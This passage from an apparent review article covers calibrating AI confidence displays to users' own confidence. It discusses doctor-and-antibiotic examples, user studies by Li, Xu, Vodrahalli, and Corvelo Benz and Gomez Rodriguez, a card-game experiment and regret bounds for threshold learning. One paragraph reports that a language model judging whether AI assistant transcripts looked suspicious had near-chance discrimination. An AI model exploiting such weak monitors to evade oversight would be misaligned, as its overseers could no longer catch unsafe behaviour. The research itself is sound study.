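A busy doctor might enter "medium" for every patient to get past the question. In the three-level example, the software would then display 0.8 for all patients with an original probability of 0.5, although only half of them have the infection. For those with an original probability of 0.4, it would display 0.2, half the true rate. If the developer refitted the correction to these answers, the software would go back to displaying 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. It would be calibrated again, but the doctor's judgment would no longer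 affect the displayed probabilities.

A doctor could do more damage if she has already decided to treat and wants the software to support her decision. If the software lets her change her entry, she can try each level until the displayed value is high enough. She gets 0.8 for every patient by entering "medium" when the original value is 0.5 and "high" when it is 0.4.

A doctor who only wants the best decision for her patient has no reason to misstate her confidence, because an honest answer gives her the most accurate display. She may be tempted to misstate it when her answer is also used for something else. In one version of the experiment by Li and colleagues, the computer chose the participant's answer or the AI's, whichever was more confident. Li and colleagues note that participants may have raised their confidence so that the computer would choose their answer, but the design could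 not show whether they did. Doctors might have a similar motive if their hospital reviewed every decision that went against the software.

Experimenters can remove careless people from their data, but a hospital can't exclude a careless doctor's patients. When Xu and colleagues measured how well people do without AI help, they excluded four of their 424 participants for failing attention checks.

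### Confidence that changes with exposure to the AI

People's confidence can also change as they work with an AI, even if they answer carefully and honestly. Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each of their own answers before seeing any AI answer. The AI was right in 32 of its 40 cases and had an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were in six groups of 45, which differed in the AI's role (adviser, equal partner, or decision-maker whom the participant only watched) and in whether participants learned the right answer after each case.

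Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI joined in, and in the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The AI's role made no significant difference, but feedback did. Without feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations and mostly stayed that way. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32 standard deviations and no longer differed significantly from the start once the AI was gone.

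Participants' accuracy did not change significantly and averaged about 64% when they worked alone. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. More confident participants were slightly more accurate at the start (a correlation of 0.17), but the relation was not significant in the later stages. Everyone saw the AI in the second stage, so the experiment cannot completely separate the AI's influence from the effect of practice.

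Li and colleagues use "confidence alignment" for this effect, in which two averages become more similar. Alignment in human-aligned calibration is instead a condition on how often the outcome occurs. If someone said "80% sure" in every case, there would be almost no gap between her confidence and this AI's, but her confidence would not help anyone tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

A shift in averages can still make a correction out of date. If a person becomes 80% sure of her answers instead of 70%, her confidence that Y = 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.80 when she answers "yes" and falls from 0.30 to 0.20 when she answers "no". With four confidence levels divided at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, her "yes" cases move from the third level to the fourth, and her "no" cases move from the second to the first.

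Suppose the developer's data included 50 patients with the same original probability. The doctor's confidence was "very high" for 20 of them, of whom 18 had the infection, and "high" for the other 30, of whom 15 had it. The software therefore displays 0.90 for "very high" and 0.50 for "high". After a few months the doctor has grown more confident, and in a similar group of 50 patients she says "very high" for 20 of the 30 she would once have rated "high". Ten of these 20 are infected. The "very high" group now has 40 patients, of whom 28, or 70%, have the infection, but the software still displays 0.90.

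This matters for a drastic treatment that gains 1 point for an infected patient and loses 4 for anyone else, so it is worth giving only when the probability of infection is above 0.8. Treating the original 20 patients gains 18 − 2 × 4 = 10 points, but treating all 40 loses 12 × 4 − 28 = 20 points.

The obvious remedy is to keep refitting the correction to recent cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume that the AI and its degree of alignment stay fixed, but point to methods that update calibration as new outcomes arrive. These methods need the outcomes of new cases, including those in which the doctor did not act. Giving doctors regular feedback might also slow the change, as it did in the income experiment.

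Jain and colleagues found that as fact-checkers gained practice, even the AI assistance that had helped them most stopped helping. Experience can change users' skill as well as their confidence. If they become more skilled, a given level of stated confidence can correspond to a different chance of being right, even if they report each level as often as before.

### When the AI is a language model

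The problems so far have come from the human's confidence, but with a language model, the AI's confidence may be the weaker input. To apply the theory to a model that answers questions, let Y = 1 mean that its answer is correct, and let acting mean accepting the answer. The user can then state her confidence after she reads the answer but before she sees the model's confidence.

A calibrated model can still be poor at discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC used earlier to compare people's confidence with the AI's. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

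Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of calculating a confidence value from the answers of the language model GPT-5-mini, including 20 that recalibrated the result. On 191 questions from eight datasets, the best method had an AUROC of 0.81 and an average calibration error of 0.03. Part of that AUROC may come from telling hard datasets from easy ones. They also tested the methods on 306 transcripts in which the model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The best AUROC on the transcripts was 0.52, although the same method had a calibration error of only 0.05. The model was right about 77% of the time, so these confidence values were hardly more useful than always showing 0.77.

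*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests treating a model as uncalibrated "for practical purposes" if its confidence scores cluster in a narrow range. The practical concern is right, but calling such a model uncalibrated implies that recalibration would fix it. Xu and colleagues point out that recalibration can't repair a confidence value that contains no signal.

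Conditional calibration can do more because it also uses the user's confidence. Suppose the model is right about 77 of 100 transcripts and displays 0.77 for all of them. The user doubts its judgment in 40 cases. The model is right in 20 of these and in 57 of the other 60. Based entirely on her doubts, the corrected display would separate the two groups, showing 0.50 when she has doubts and 0.95 when she does not.

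It is unclear whether real users could state their confidence in the way the guarantees require. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority vote of human raters was slightly more accurate than the model on one of the three sets of transcripts (83% against 82%). On another set, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time on a yes-or-no question, against 58% for the model.

Some language models do have useful confidence values. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that rated each sentence up to 50 times, and they used the share of ratings that agreed with the majority as its confidence. The model was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. This implies that it was correct on about 92% of the rest. How well confidence separates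 right answers from wrong ones therefore depends on the task and the method, and a developer has to measure it for each use.

Common tests of language models are poorly suited to this. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, all meant to help users make decisions, and found few studies with people. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods used, none involved high stakes, and only one deliberately included questions without a single certain answer. Such benchmarks can't show how a model would perform in a case like the antibiotic decision, where patients who look alike can have different outcomes.

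Chatbot users often mention their own opinion in the question, so the model's confidence may already depend on that opinion in some unknown way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a weak to moderate positive correlation between models' uncertainty and people's. Such a correlation does not make a language model's confidence correct for a user who has stated hers, but binning by the user's confidence could.

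## Experiments with people

The theorems concern the best result a user could reach with a given display, not what people do with it. Two studies by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez test whether people decide better when the AI's confidence is better aligned with their own. The 2023 study reanalysed data from an experiment on four tasks, and the 2025 study deliberately varied alignment in a card game.

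### Four tasks from an earlier experiment

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues had collected the data for *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which tested whether people use the same advice differently when they believe it comes from an AI rather than from other people. Each of the four tasks had 32 items with two possible answers. Participants decided which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, then saw the advice and could move the slider. They never learned whether they or the advice had been right.

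For the reanalysis, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept only participants from the United States who had heard that the advice was 80% accurate. This left 15,063 predictions by 471 people, about 32 each. They sorted people's initial confidence into three levels of equal size and the AI's confidence into eight intervals, and ignored combinations of the two with fewer than 30 predictions. The two calibration errors in the table are the average and the largest gap between the AI's confidence and the actual frequency.

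| Task | EAE | MAE | Average calibration error | Largest calibration error | AUC, AI alone | AUC, people alone | AUC, people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.00045 | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.186 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.0038 | 0.224 | 0.085 | 0.310 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Cities | 0.000062 | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.158 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Census | 0.0090 | 0.298 | 0.109 | 0.270 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

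Cities was the best-aligned task, with only one pair of cells in the wrong order. It was also the only task where people advised by the AI had a higher AUC than the AI alone.

This is weak support for the theory. The lead on cities is only 0.3 percentage points, and people were just 0.1 points behind the AI on census, the worst-aligned task. They were furthest behind on art (4.7 points), which had the second-best alignment. With only 32 items per task, even the lead on cities could be due to which photographs were used. An AUC of 84% from 16 positive and 16 negative items has a standard error of about 7 points. The error is smaller when comparing two AUCs on the same items, but 0.3 points is still far too little to generalise from.

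People's gains from the advice fit the theory better. Their AUC rose by 9.3 points on art, 5.7 on cities, 4.0 on sarcasm and 2.6 on census, so the two better-aligned tasks had the larger gains. But people also had the most to gain on art, where the AI led them by 14.0 points, compared with 2.7 on census. Across the four tasks, this lead predicts the ranking of the gains exactly as well as alignment does.

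The special position of cities also depends on using AUC as the measure. Vodrahalli and colleagues reported accuracy for 436 people in their main experiments. Averaged over the two supposed sources of advice, accuracy after advice was about 75% on art (against an expected 76.6% for the advice itself), 77% on cities (80.5%), 76% on sarcasm (78.9%) and 73% on census (73.4%). By this measure, people matched the advice on census and fell furthest short of it on cities, the reverse of what the theory would suggest. The two samples are not identical and the averages are approximate, but because the result reverses with the measure, it is weak evidence for or against the theory.

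### Other differences between the tasks

Nobody varied alignment within a task, so any other difference between the tasks could explain the results. The AI's confidence was also best calibrated, in the ordinary sense, on the cities task. People's beliefs about the advice differed too. On the sarcasm task, 80% of participants thought that people would do better than an AI, while on each of the other tasks most favoured the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that such beliefs influenced how often people used the advice at all.

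People often ignored the AI's advice, changing their answers after seeing it in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the advice's supposed source. This alone could explain why they usually did worse than the AI, even without misalignment between its confidence and theirs.

The alignment errors partly depend on an arbitrary choice. For paintings and photographs, neither answer is naturally the positive one, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez chose at random for each item which answer to count as Y = 1. Another draw would have given different errors. The random coding may also have helped make art and cities the two best-aligned tasks. When the coding is fixed, a shared tendency towards one answer, such as underestimating people's incomes, can mostly affect one end of the scale, while random coding spreads the effect over both ends. Each of the eight intervals also contains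 the equivalent of only about four of the 32 items, so one misleading photograph can create or remove a violation.

### An "AI" made from human answers

Vodrahalli and colleagues produced the advice by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants who had worked without advice, not by using a classifier, as the 2023 paper describes. To make the advice more varied and less accurate, they then shifted it at random for each participant. They moved it towards the right answer by a fifth of the slider's length in a quarter of cases, moved it away by the same amount in another quarter, and left it unchanged in the rest.

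The theory is about people who know something the AI does not, but here the advisers had seen exactly what the participants saw. A participant who grew up in Chicago might recognise a street that most of the 50 advisers did not, but participants had no separate information, such as a patient's history that only the doctor has. The advice also contained the crowd's typical mistakes, and a trained model would probably make different ones. The random shifts depended on the right answer, which real software would not know. The alignment errors in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital would find if it measured its own software.

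In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also call the participants "real human experts", although these were members of the public working online. They are more careful in the discussion, where they acknowledge that the data could not show whether better alignment improves decisions within a single task, and ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution until someone tests this experimentally.

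### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran their own experiment two years later. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, stated a confidence between 0 and 100 that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. The participant then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end. Unlike in the earlier experiment, participants saw the drawn card after every round, so they had some chance to learn how far to trust the AI.

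The study recruited 703 people online. Of these, 302 supplied data only for recalibrating the AI, and the other 401 played in one of four groups. Three rounds were attention checks, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez excluded anyone whose confidence was unusually far from the average in more than one of them. This left 260 people in the calibration sample and 340 in the four groups.

Each of the AI's twelve values belonged to two kinds of pile, one with more red than the value implied and one with less. The AI was calibrated because every participant played each kind once.

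To vary alignment, the experimenters biased which 21 cards people saw:

- In the *unbiased* group, the 21 cards were a random sample of the pile.
- In the *away* group, the bias exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. If the pile had more red than the AI's number implied, each remaining red card was four times as likely to be the next one shown as each remaining black card. If the pile had less red, the bias favoured black.
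- In the *towards* group, the bias went the other way and pulled the visible cards towards the AI's number, often past it.
- The *recalibrated* group saw cards with the same bias as the towards group, but the AI's number had been corrected for people's stated confidence.

The table shows roughly how many of the 21 visible cards would be red, on average, for each of four invented piles. The AI's numbers and the strength of the bias come from the game.

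| Red cards in pile of 65 | AI shows | Unbiased | Away | Towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46% | 12.9 | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 46% | 6.5 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| 25 | 23% | 8.1 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

When the AI shows 46%, participants in the towards group see mostly black cards from the pile that is mostly red, and mostly red cards from the pile that is mostly black. Their confidence in red is therefore higher when red is less likely, the same kind of reversal as in the three-level example. In the unbiased and away groups, confidence and the true share of red rise together.

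The bias worked as intended. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured these errors, with confidence sorted into four levels:

| Group | People analysed | EAE | MAE | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 79 | 0.00030 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Away | 85 | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Towards | 85 | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Recalibrated | 91 | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Recalibration lowered the MAE from 0.20 to 0.12. The paper's text says it also reduced the EAE "by a third", but the figures show a fall of 66%, to about a third of its earlier value.

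### Matching rates and evidence ratios

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the groups by their matching rate, the share of final guesses that agree with the colour of most cards in the pile. Someone who had seen all 65 cards would guess this colour. Counting points would be noisy, because a sensible guess can still lose when the computer happens to draw the rarer colour.

They calculated the matching rate separately for rounds in which the first guess was wrong in this sense and rounds in which it was right. For example, if a participant's first guess is wrong in eight rounds and she switches to the right colour in two of them after seeing the AI's number, her matching rate after a wrong first guess is 0.25. If her first guess is right in the other 16 rounds and she keeps the right colour in 12, her matching rate after a right first guess is 0.75. The first rate measures how often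 the AI helps people correct a mistake, and the second measures how often they keep a right guess after seeing the AI's number.

The evidence ratio comes from a statistical model of these rates that also accounts for some participants being better than others. It is the probability that a rate is higher in one group than in another, divided by the probability that it is not. A ratio of 1 means both directions are equally likely, and a ratio of 100 means a probability of about 99% that the rate is higher. The ratio measures certainty about the direction of a difference, not the size of the difference.

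| Comparison | After a wrong first guess | After a right first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Away and unbiased groups, each against the towards group | at least 0.15 higher (ratios above 100) | 0.01 and 0.02 lower (ratios below 1) |
| Recalibrated group against the towards group | 0.02 higher (ratio 2.59) | 0.02 higher (ratio above 100) |

So in the better-aligned groups, people corrected many more of their mistakes and gave up slightly more of their good guesses. Recalibration helped a little in both situations. The evidence is weak after a wrong first guess, where the ratio of 2.59 corresponds to a 72% probability that the rate really was higher. The evidence for the same difference of 0.02 is much stronger after a right first guess, presumably because there were many more such rounds.

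The gain of 0.15 applies only to rounds that began with a mistake. If, for illustration, one first guess in four was wrong, a gain of 0.15 in those rounds and a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 in the others would add two or three right answers per hundred rounds. Recalibration, with a gain of 0.02 in both kinds of round, would add two. The overall benefits could therefore be much closer than a comparison of 0.15 with 0.02 would imply.

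### Alignment or better-timed advice?

The unbiased, away and towards groups all had the same AI, but they had seen different evidence for themselves. Alignment is a relation between the AI's confidence and the person's, so an experiment that varies alignment while keeping the AI the same has to vary something on the person's side. But the bias also changed which mistakes people made, and how useful the AI's confidence was when they made them.

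The invented piles illustrate this. In the towards group, the cards mislead people about both piles for which the AI shows 46%. For the pile with 40 red cards, the AI's number also favours black, which confirms the mistake. For the pile with 20, the number correctly favours black, but 46% gives people little reason to change their minds. In the away group, the cards are misleading for the pile with 25 red cards, which looks mostly red. The AI shows 23% for this pile, a clear and correct signal to switch to black. Even if both groups used the AI's number in the same way, the away group would correct more of its mistakes.

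Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that separate matching rates for right and wrong first guesses account for the different number of misleading rounds in each group. These rates do account for the number of misleading rounds, but not for differences in kind. Since the bias influenced the first guess, the rounds with a wrong first guess in one group are not comparable with those in another. A fairer comparison would use rounds with the same kind of pile, first guess and stated confidence in each group, though with about 80 people per group, each category would contain few rounds.

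In the better-aligned groups, the AI's number and the person's first guess also pointed to different colours in more situations, which gave people more reason to reconsider. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) found a related effect in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, which reports experiments with 901 people. Participants were more willing to accept opposing advice from decision aids whose errors resembled human errors, but less similar aids opposed them more often and so had more influence on their decisions overall. Something similar may have happened in the card game. The towards group saw cards that agreed too well with the AI, which left the AI fewer chances to change a wrong guess.

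The experiment shows that the same calibrated number can be much more useful to people with some kinds of evidence than to people with others, but it does not isolate alignment as the reason. Alignment may help by leading the AI to contradict people when they are wrong, which would make it most useful. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the definition of alignment does not require such contradiction, as the display that always showed 0.5 illustrated.

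### The theoretical limit was almost the same

The theorem about calibration doesn't explain the size of the difference either, because the limit it sets, the accuracy of the best monotone guess, was almost the same in all groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that the accuracy of people's actual final guesses differed more than the limit did. People in the towards group therefore did worse mainly because they fell further short of the limit.

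Their first guesses were not much worse either, predicting the drawn card correctly in 65.8% to 68.1% of cases, depending on the group. The most likely explanation for the gap is how people combined their impression with the AI's number. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that with more rounds, participants in the better-aligned groups could also have learned when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Alignment would then be valuable because it helps people find a good decision rule, even where one exists without alignment. But 24 rounds are too few to test that, and the published comparisons do not separate early rounds from late ones.

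### The recalibrated AI

Comparing the recalibrated group with the towards group is a better test of the remedy, because both groups played the same kinds of pile with the same bias in the visible cards, and only the AI's number differed. Changing that number is also the only one of the changes that a developer could make, since developers cannot choose what a doctor notices about a patient. Ordinary calibration barely changed (the average error was 0.036 before and 0.033 after), so better ordinary calibration probably does not explain the improvement.

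The improvement was small, possibly in part because the correction was incomplete. The MAE was still twice that of the unbiased group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer bins or more calibration data.

The instructions may have been another obstacle. All groups were told that the AI saw every card in the pile but could make unknown errors. Nobody told the recalibrated group that the AI's number now took their own stated confidence into account. They therefore couldn't know to simply guess red whenever it was above 50%, and they may have counted their first impressions twice.

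In another respect, the test was easier than real life. The experimenters calculated the correction from the true share of red cards in each pile, which is far more informative than the colour of a single drawn card. A hospital has only the equivalent of the single card, because it learns whether a patient was infected but never how probable the infection had been. It would need many more cases to estimate each rate equally well.

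The exclusions could also matter because the effect is only 0.02. The attention checks removed 17 of 102 people from the towards group and 9 of 100 from the recalibrated group. A difference of this size can easily arise by chance, but if the people who failed the checks also played differently, removing more of them from one group could have shifted the comparison slightly in either direction.

### Experts and replications

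No independent group seems to have repeated the card game or tested human-aligned calibration in another task. Corvelo Benz and colleagues reused both datasets in 2026 to study how quickly a learner could find good decision rules, but they ran no new experiment with people. *Learning to Trust* is closer to an outside test, since it varied how an AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. Its participants had more trouble when higher confidence meant lower accuracy than when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. This fits the idea that the order of the displayed values matters more to users than their exact size. But the participants had no useful information of their own, so the experiment could not examine how the AI's confidence related to theirs.

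Evidence from experts is even scarcer. Vodrahalli and colleagues also gave their advice task to dermatologists, who had to decide whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The results resembled those for the public, but the researchers were again testing whether the supposed source of the advice mattered. The 2023 reanalysis did not include the dermatologists, and nobody appears to have published alignment errors for them.

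In a direct test, doctors would state their confidence and then see, at random, either the ordinary calibrated probability or one corrected for their answer, with an explanation of what the number includes. If the correction raised the share of right decisions from 80% to 82%, about the same improvement as in the card game, the test would need about 6,000 decisions with each display to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. It would need more if each doctor made many of the decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

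## Learning when to rely on the AI over repeated decisions

Even if a good monotone rule exists, the decision-maker still has to find it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues study how much she loses before she finds the best rule, and whether alignment reduces that loss. In their model, she starts without knowing how her own confidence and the AI's relate to the outcome. She decides T cases in sequence and improves her rule as she sees the outcomes.

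### Regret and full feedback

Regret is the expected utility that the learner loses over the whole series compared with someone who used the best rule for H and B from the start. In the three-level example, prescribing in a cell with an infection rate of 0.2 is right 20% of the time and not prescribing is right 80% of the time, so each time the learner prescribes there adds 0.6 to her regret. Following the best rule adds nothing, even when it is wrong about a patient. If the learner's decisions keep approaching the best rule, her average regret per case falls towards zero.

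The model assumes full feedback, meaning the learner sees the outcome of every case, whatever she decided. Once the doctor knows whether a patient had the infection, she can work out the utility of both prescribing and not prescribing. This assumption is realistic if she sends a sample to the laboratory and decides about the antibiotic before the result arrives. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also give the example of traders, who can follow the prices of stocks they did not buy. Slivkins (2019) covers the general theory of such problems in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*.

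### Without alignment, every pair is a separate problem

The paper's first theorem is a lower bound. For any method of learning, there is some decision problem in which the expected regret is at least of the order

√(|H| · |B| · T),

where |H| is again the number of human confidence levels and |B| is the number of values the AI can display.

The product |H| · |B| is the number of pairs of confidences. If nothing connects the infection rates of different pairs, the doctor learns nothing about patients with "low" and 0.50 from those with "low" and 0.40, so she has to learn about each pair from its own cases. The proof uses problems in which one of the two decisions, chosen at random, is slightly better at each pair. With M equally common pairs, she sees about T/M cases of each. From n cases, she can detect a difference of about 1/√n, so for much of the series she cannot detect a difference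 of about √(M/T). Losing a fixed fraction of that amount in each of T cases gives a total loss of the order T · √(M/T) = √(M · T).

This is a worst case, and many problems are much easier. Suppose the doctor in the three-level example keeps a separate tally for each cell, follows the majority of past outcomes there, and does not prescribe if there is a tie. Her total expected regret is about 5 points however many patients she sees, while the formula gives 77 for six cells and 1,000 patients. Her regret is low because rates of 0.2 and 0.8 are so far from the threshold of 0.5 that a few patients per cell are usually enough to learn the right decision.

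### One threshold for each level of human confidence

Perfect alignment connects the pairs, because the best rule then has a single cut-off on the displayed value at each level of the doctor's confidence. She should act when

b > b*(h),

where b*(h) is the highest displayed value at which the chance of Y = 1 is still no greater than c. If there is no such value at some level, she should act on every case at that level.

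With four levels of human confidence and 100 displayed values, this means learning four thresholds instead of 400 separate decisions. After 1,000 cases, the learner has an average of 250 cases for each threshold, but only 2.5 for each pair of confidence level and displayed value.

### How Algorithm 1 finds the thresholds

The learner in the paper, called Algorithm 1, goes through the same steps for every new case:

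1. Take the past cases with the same level of human confidence.
2. For each candidate threshold, calculate the average utility in those cases if the learner had acted only above it.
3. Choose the threshold with the highest average, and act if the current displayed value is above it.
4. Observe the outcome and add the case to the record.

Suppose the doctor's confidence in a new patient is low, and she has seen 30 earlier patients at that level. She gains 30 points for each infected patient she treats with the antibiotic and loses 10 for each uninfected patient she treats.

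| Software displayed | Patients | Infected | Points if she had treated them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 1 | −60 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1 | −10 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 4 | 110 |

Treating every patient would have gained 60 points. Treating only those for whom the software displayed more than 0.10 would have gained 120, compared with 100 for a threshold of 0.20 and 110 for 0.40. Algorithm 1 therefore treats the new patient if the software displays more than 0.10.

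A doctor who kept separate tallies would not treat patients at 0.40, because only one in five of them had the infection, which is below her threshold of 0.25. Algorithm 1 treats them because it uses the records at 0.20 and 0.40 together. Under perfect alignment, the true infection rate at 0.40 is at least as high as at 0.20, so chance must have distorted at least one of the two records.

Each outcome also helps evaluate every candidate threshold. An infected patient at 0.40 adds 30 points to the total for each threshold below 0.40, whether or not the doctor treated him. This is why the number of displayed values does not affect how fast the algorithm learns. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an estimated distribution at all its points at once. Whether the software uses ten values or a million, with 1,000 cases there is at least a 95% chance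 that the observed shares of cases at or below each value are all within 4.3 percentage points of the true shares.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, under perfect alignment, the expected regret of Algorithm 1 is at most of the order

√(|H| · T · log T).

### How much alignment saves

The table compares the two formulas for four levels of human confidence and 1,000 cases. It ignores constant factors and uses the natural logarithm.

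| Values the AI can display | Without alignment, √(\|H\|·\|B\|·T) | With perfect alignment, √(\|H\|·T·log T) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 141 | 166 |
| 13 | 228 | 166 |
| 100 | 632 | 166 |

By these formulas, alignment helps only if the AI's confidence can take more than about log T distinct values, which is 6.9 for T = 1,000 cases. With fewer values, alignment does no harm, since the learner could still keep separate tallies.

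The figures show how regret grows, not how many points a doctor would lose. With its constants, and with utilities between 0 and 1, the main term of the bound for Algorithm 1 is

2 · √(18 · |H| · T · log(6 · |H| · T³)).

For four levels and 1,000 cases, the bound is about 2,624 points, but the most anyone can lose is one point per case, or 1,000 in total. The bound falls below one point per case only after about 8,800 cases.

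The logarithm is probably an artifact of the proof, which requires all the estimates to be accurate throughout the series. Expected regret depends only on their average error, and applying the same inequality to that error seems to give a bound of order √(|H| · T). The figure in the right-hand column would then be 63, and alignment would help even with five displayed values.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, of the order √(T · log T), which gives 83. They estimate the utility of the whole set of thresholds from all the cases together, instead of treating each level separately. The bound requires that the possible displayed values be countable, as they are on any digital screen, and that √|H| grow no faster than log T.

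The paper describes this bound as independent of the human confidence levels, but that is true only if the number of levels is fixed. The last line of the proof still contains √|H| under the root, and including it raises the figure from 83 to 118. This is lower than 166, but the improvement is modest when people use only a few levels.

### Tests on existing data

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Algorithm 1 with a learner that keeps separate tallies, using data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Each decision scored 1 point if right and −1 if wrong. The card game had about 2,000 records per group, and the other tasks had between 2,878 and 4,701 each. The learners went through the records in random order, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

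Algorithm 1 had lower regret in all four card-game groups and on the art, sarcasm and cities tasks, but not on the census task. It had lower regret even in the recalibrated card-game group, where the AI had only five values at each level of human confidence, fewer than log T. This is another sign that the published bound is too pessimistic for small numbers of values.

None of the datasets had perfect alignment, but Algorithm 1 needs only the weaker condition that, at each level of human confidence, the chance of Y = 1 does not fall as the AI confidence rises. That chance may still fall as human confidence rises. In the glandular fever outbreak, where patients rated "low" were infected more often than those rated "high", the algorithm could set a higher threshold at "high", although the resulting rule would violate monotone reliance. The results therefore support the value of order in the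 AI's confidence but do not show that full alignment is necessary.

As noted earlier, the census task clearly violates this condition. Its maximum alignment error was 0.673, compared with 0.130 on the next-worst task, sarcasm. (The 2023 reanalysis found 0.298 and 0.224 for the same two tasks, but it used three levels of human confidence and eight intervals of AI confidence, instead of four and ten. The measure clearly depends on how finely one divides the data.)

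In the three-level example, such a violation prevents Algorithm 1 from learning the best rule. When the doctor's confidence is high, the infection rates at the three displayed values are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, so no single threshold gives the right decision for all three. The best set of thresholds has an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the best rule. Algorithm 1 therefore loses about 100 points in every 1,000 cases, however long it runs, while the learner with separate tallies loses about 5 points in total. A cautious learner could start with thresholds and switch to separate tallies once the data clearly contradict the assumed order.

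The paper's appendix uses the 2023 guarantee for approximate alignment to put an upper bound on this permanent loss, with the maximum alignment error as α. For the census task, the bound is 0.673 × (2 + 3/2 × 2), or about 3.4 points per case. A wrong decision loses at most 2 points, so the bound is uninformative for this task, where the algorithm failed.

### From an idealised learner to people

Algorithm 1 is a way to measure how hard the learning problem is. Corvelo Benz and colleagues say that it should not replace the human decision-maker, and they do not claim that people learn this way. To follow it, a doctor would need to remember what the AI showed and the outcome for every past patient at each level of her confidence, and recalculate the best threshold each time. The algorithm also learned from about 2,000 card games pooled from many people, while each participant had played only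 24. Whether alignment helps real users learn faster is still an open question.

People seem to need feedback as much as the model assumes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed consistently helpful models 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time. The models gave their advice in conversation rather than as a displayed probability, but a user who never sees outcomes would have just as little basis for correcting a threshold. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise found no overall learning in an experiment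 that gave people AI recommendations without explicit feedback.

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also tended to rely heavily on the model at first, and trusted it less only when they saw it was wrong. Algorithm 1 does not start with this reliance, so its regret may poorly predict real users' early mistakes.

### When only one decision reveals the outcome

In many settings, the learner sees the outcome only if she acts. A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants one. If Y means that a patient benefits from a treatment, rather than that the patient has an infection a laboratory can detect, the doctor observes Y only in the patients she treats. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies this kind of partial feedback, named after the problem of sorting apples when the only way to tell whether one is good is to bite it.

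Partial feedback can make an early mistake permanent. If the first few patients the doctor treats at "low" do not benefit, she may stop treating at that level and then never see the evidence that would change her mind. To keep learning, she would have to treat some patients even though she expects the treatment to do them more harm than good, which may be hard to justify.

If too few patients benefit at 0.60, alignment would let her infer that the treatment is not worthwhile at lower displayed values either. But if many benefit at 0.60, she still would not know whether to treat at 0.40. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that their lower bound extends to partial feedback, but they leave open how much alignment can speed up learning in that setting.

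### When the AI or the user changes

The model assumes that the AI and its alignment with the user stay fixed, and shuffling the records removed any change over time from the experiments. If a software update or a shift in the doctor's own confidence forced her to start learning again after every 200 cases, the figure for Algorithm 1 over 1,000 cases would rise from 166 to about 326, because she would go through the early stage, when the figure grows fastest, five times. With a conditionally calibrated display, the developer would do most of this learning instead of the doctor.

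## Combining two calibrated judgments

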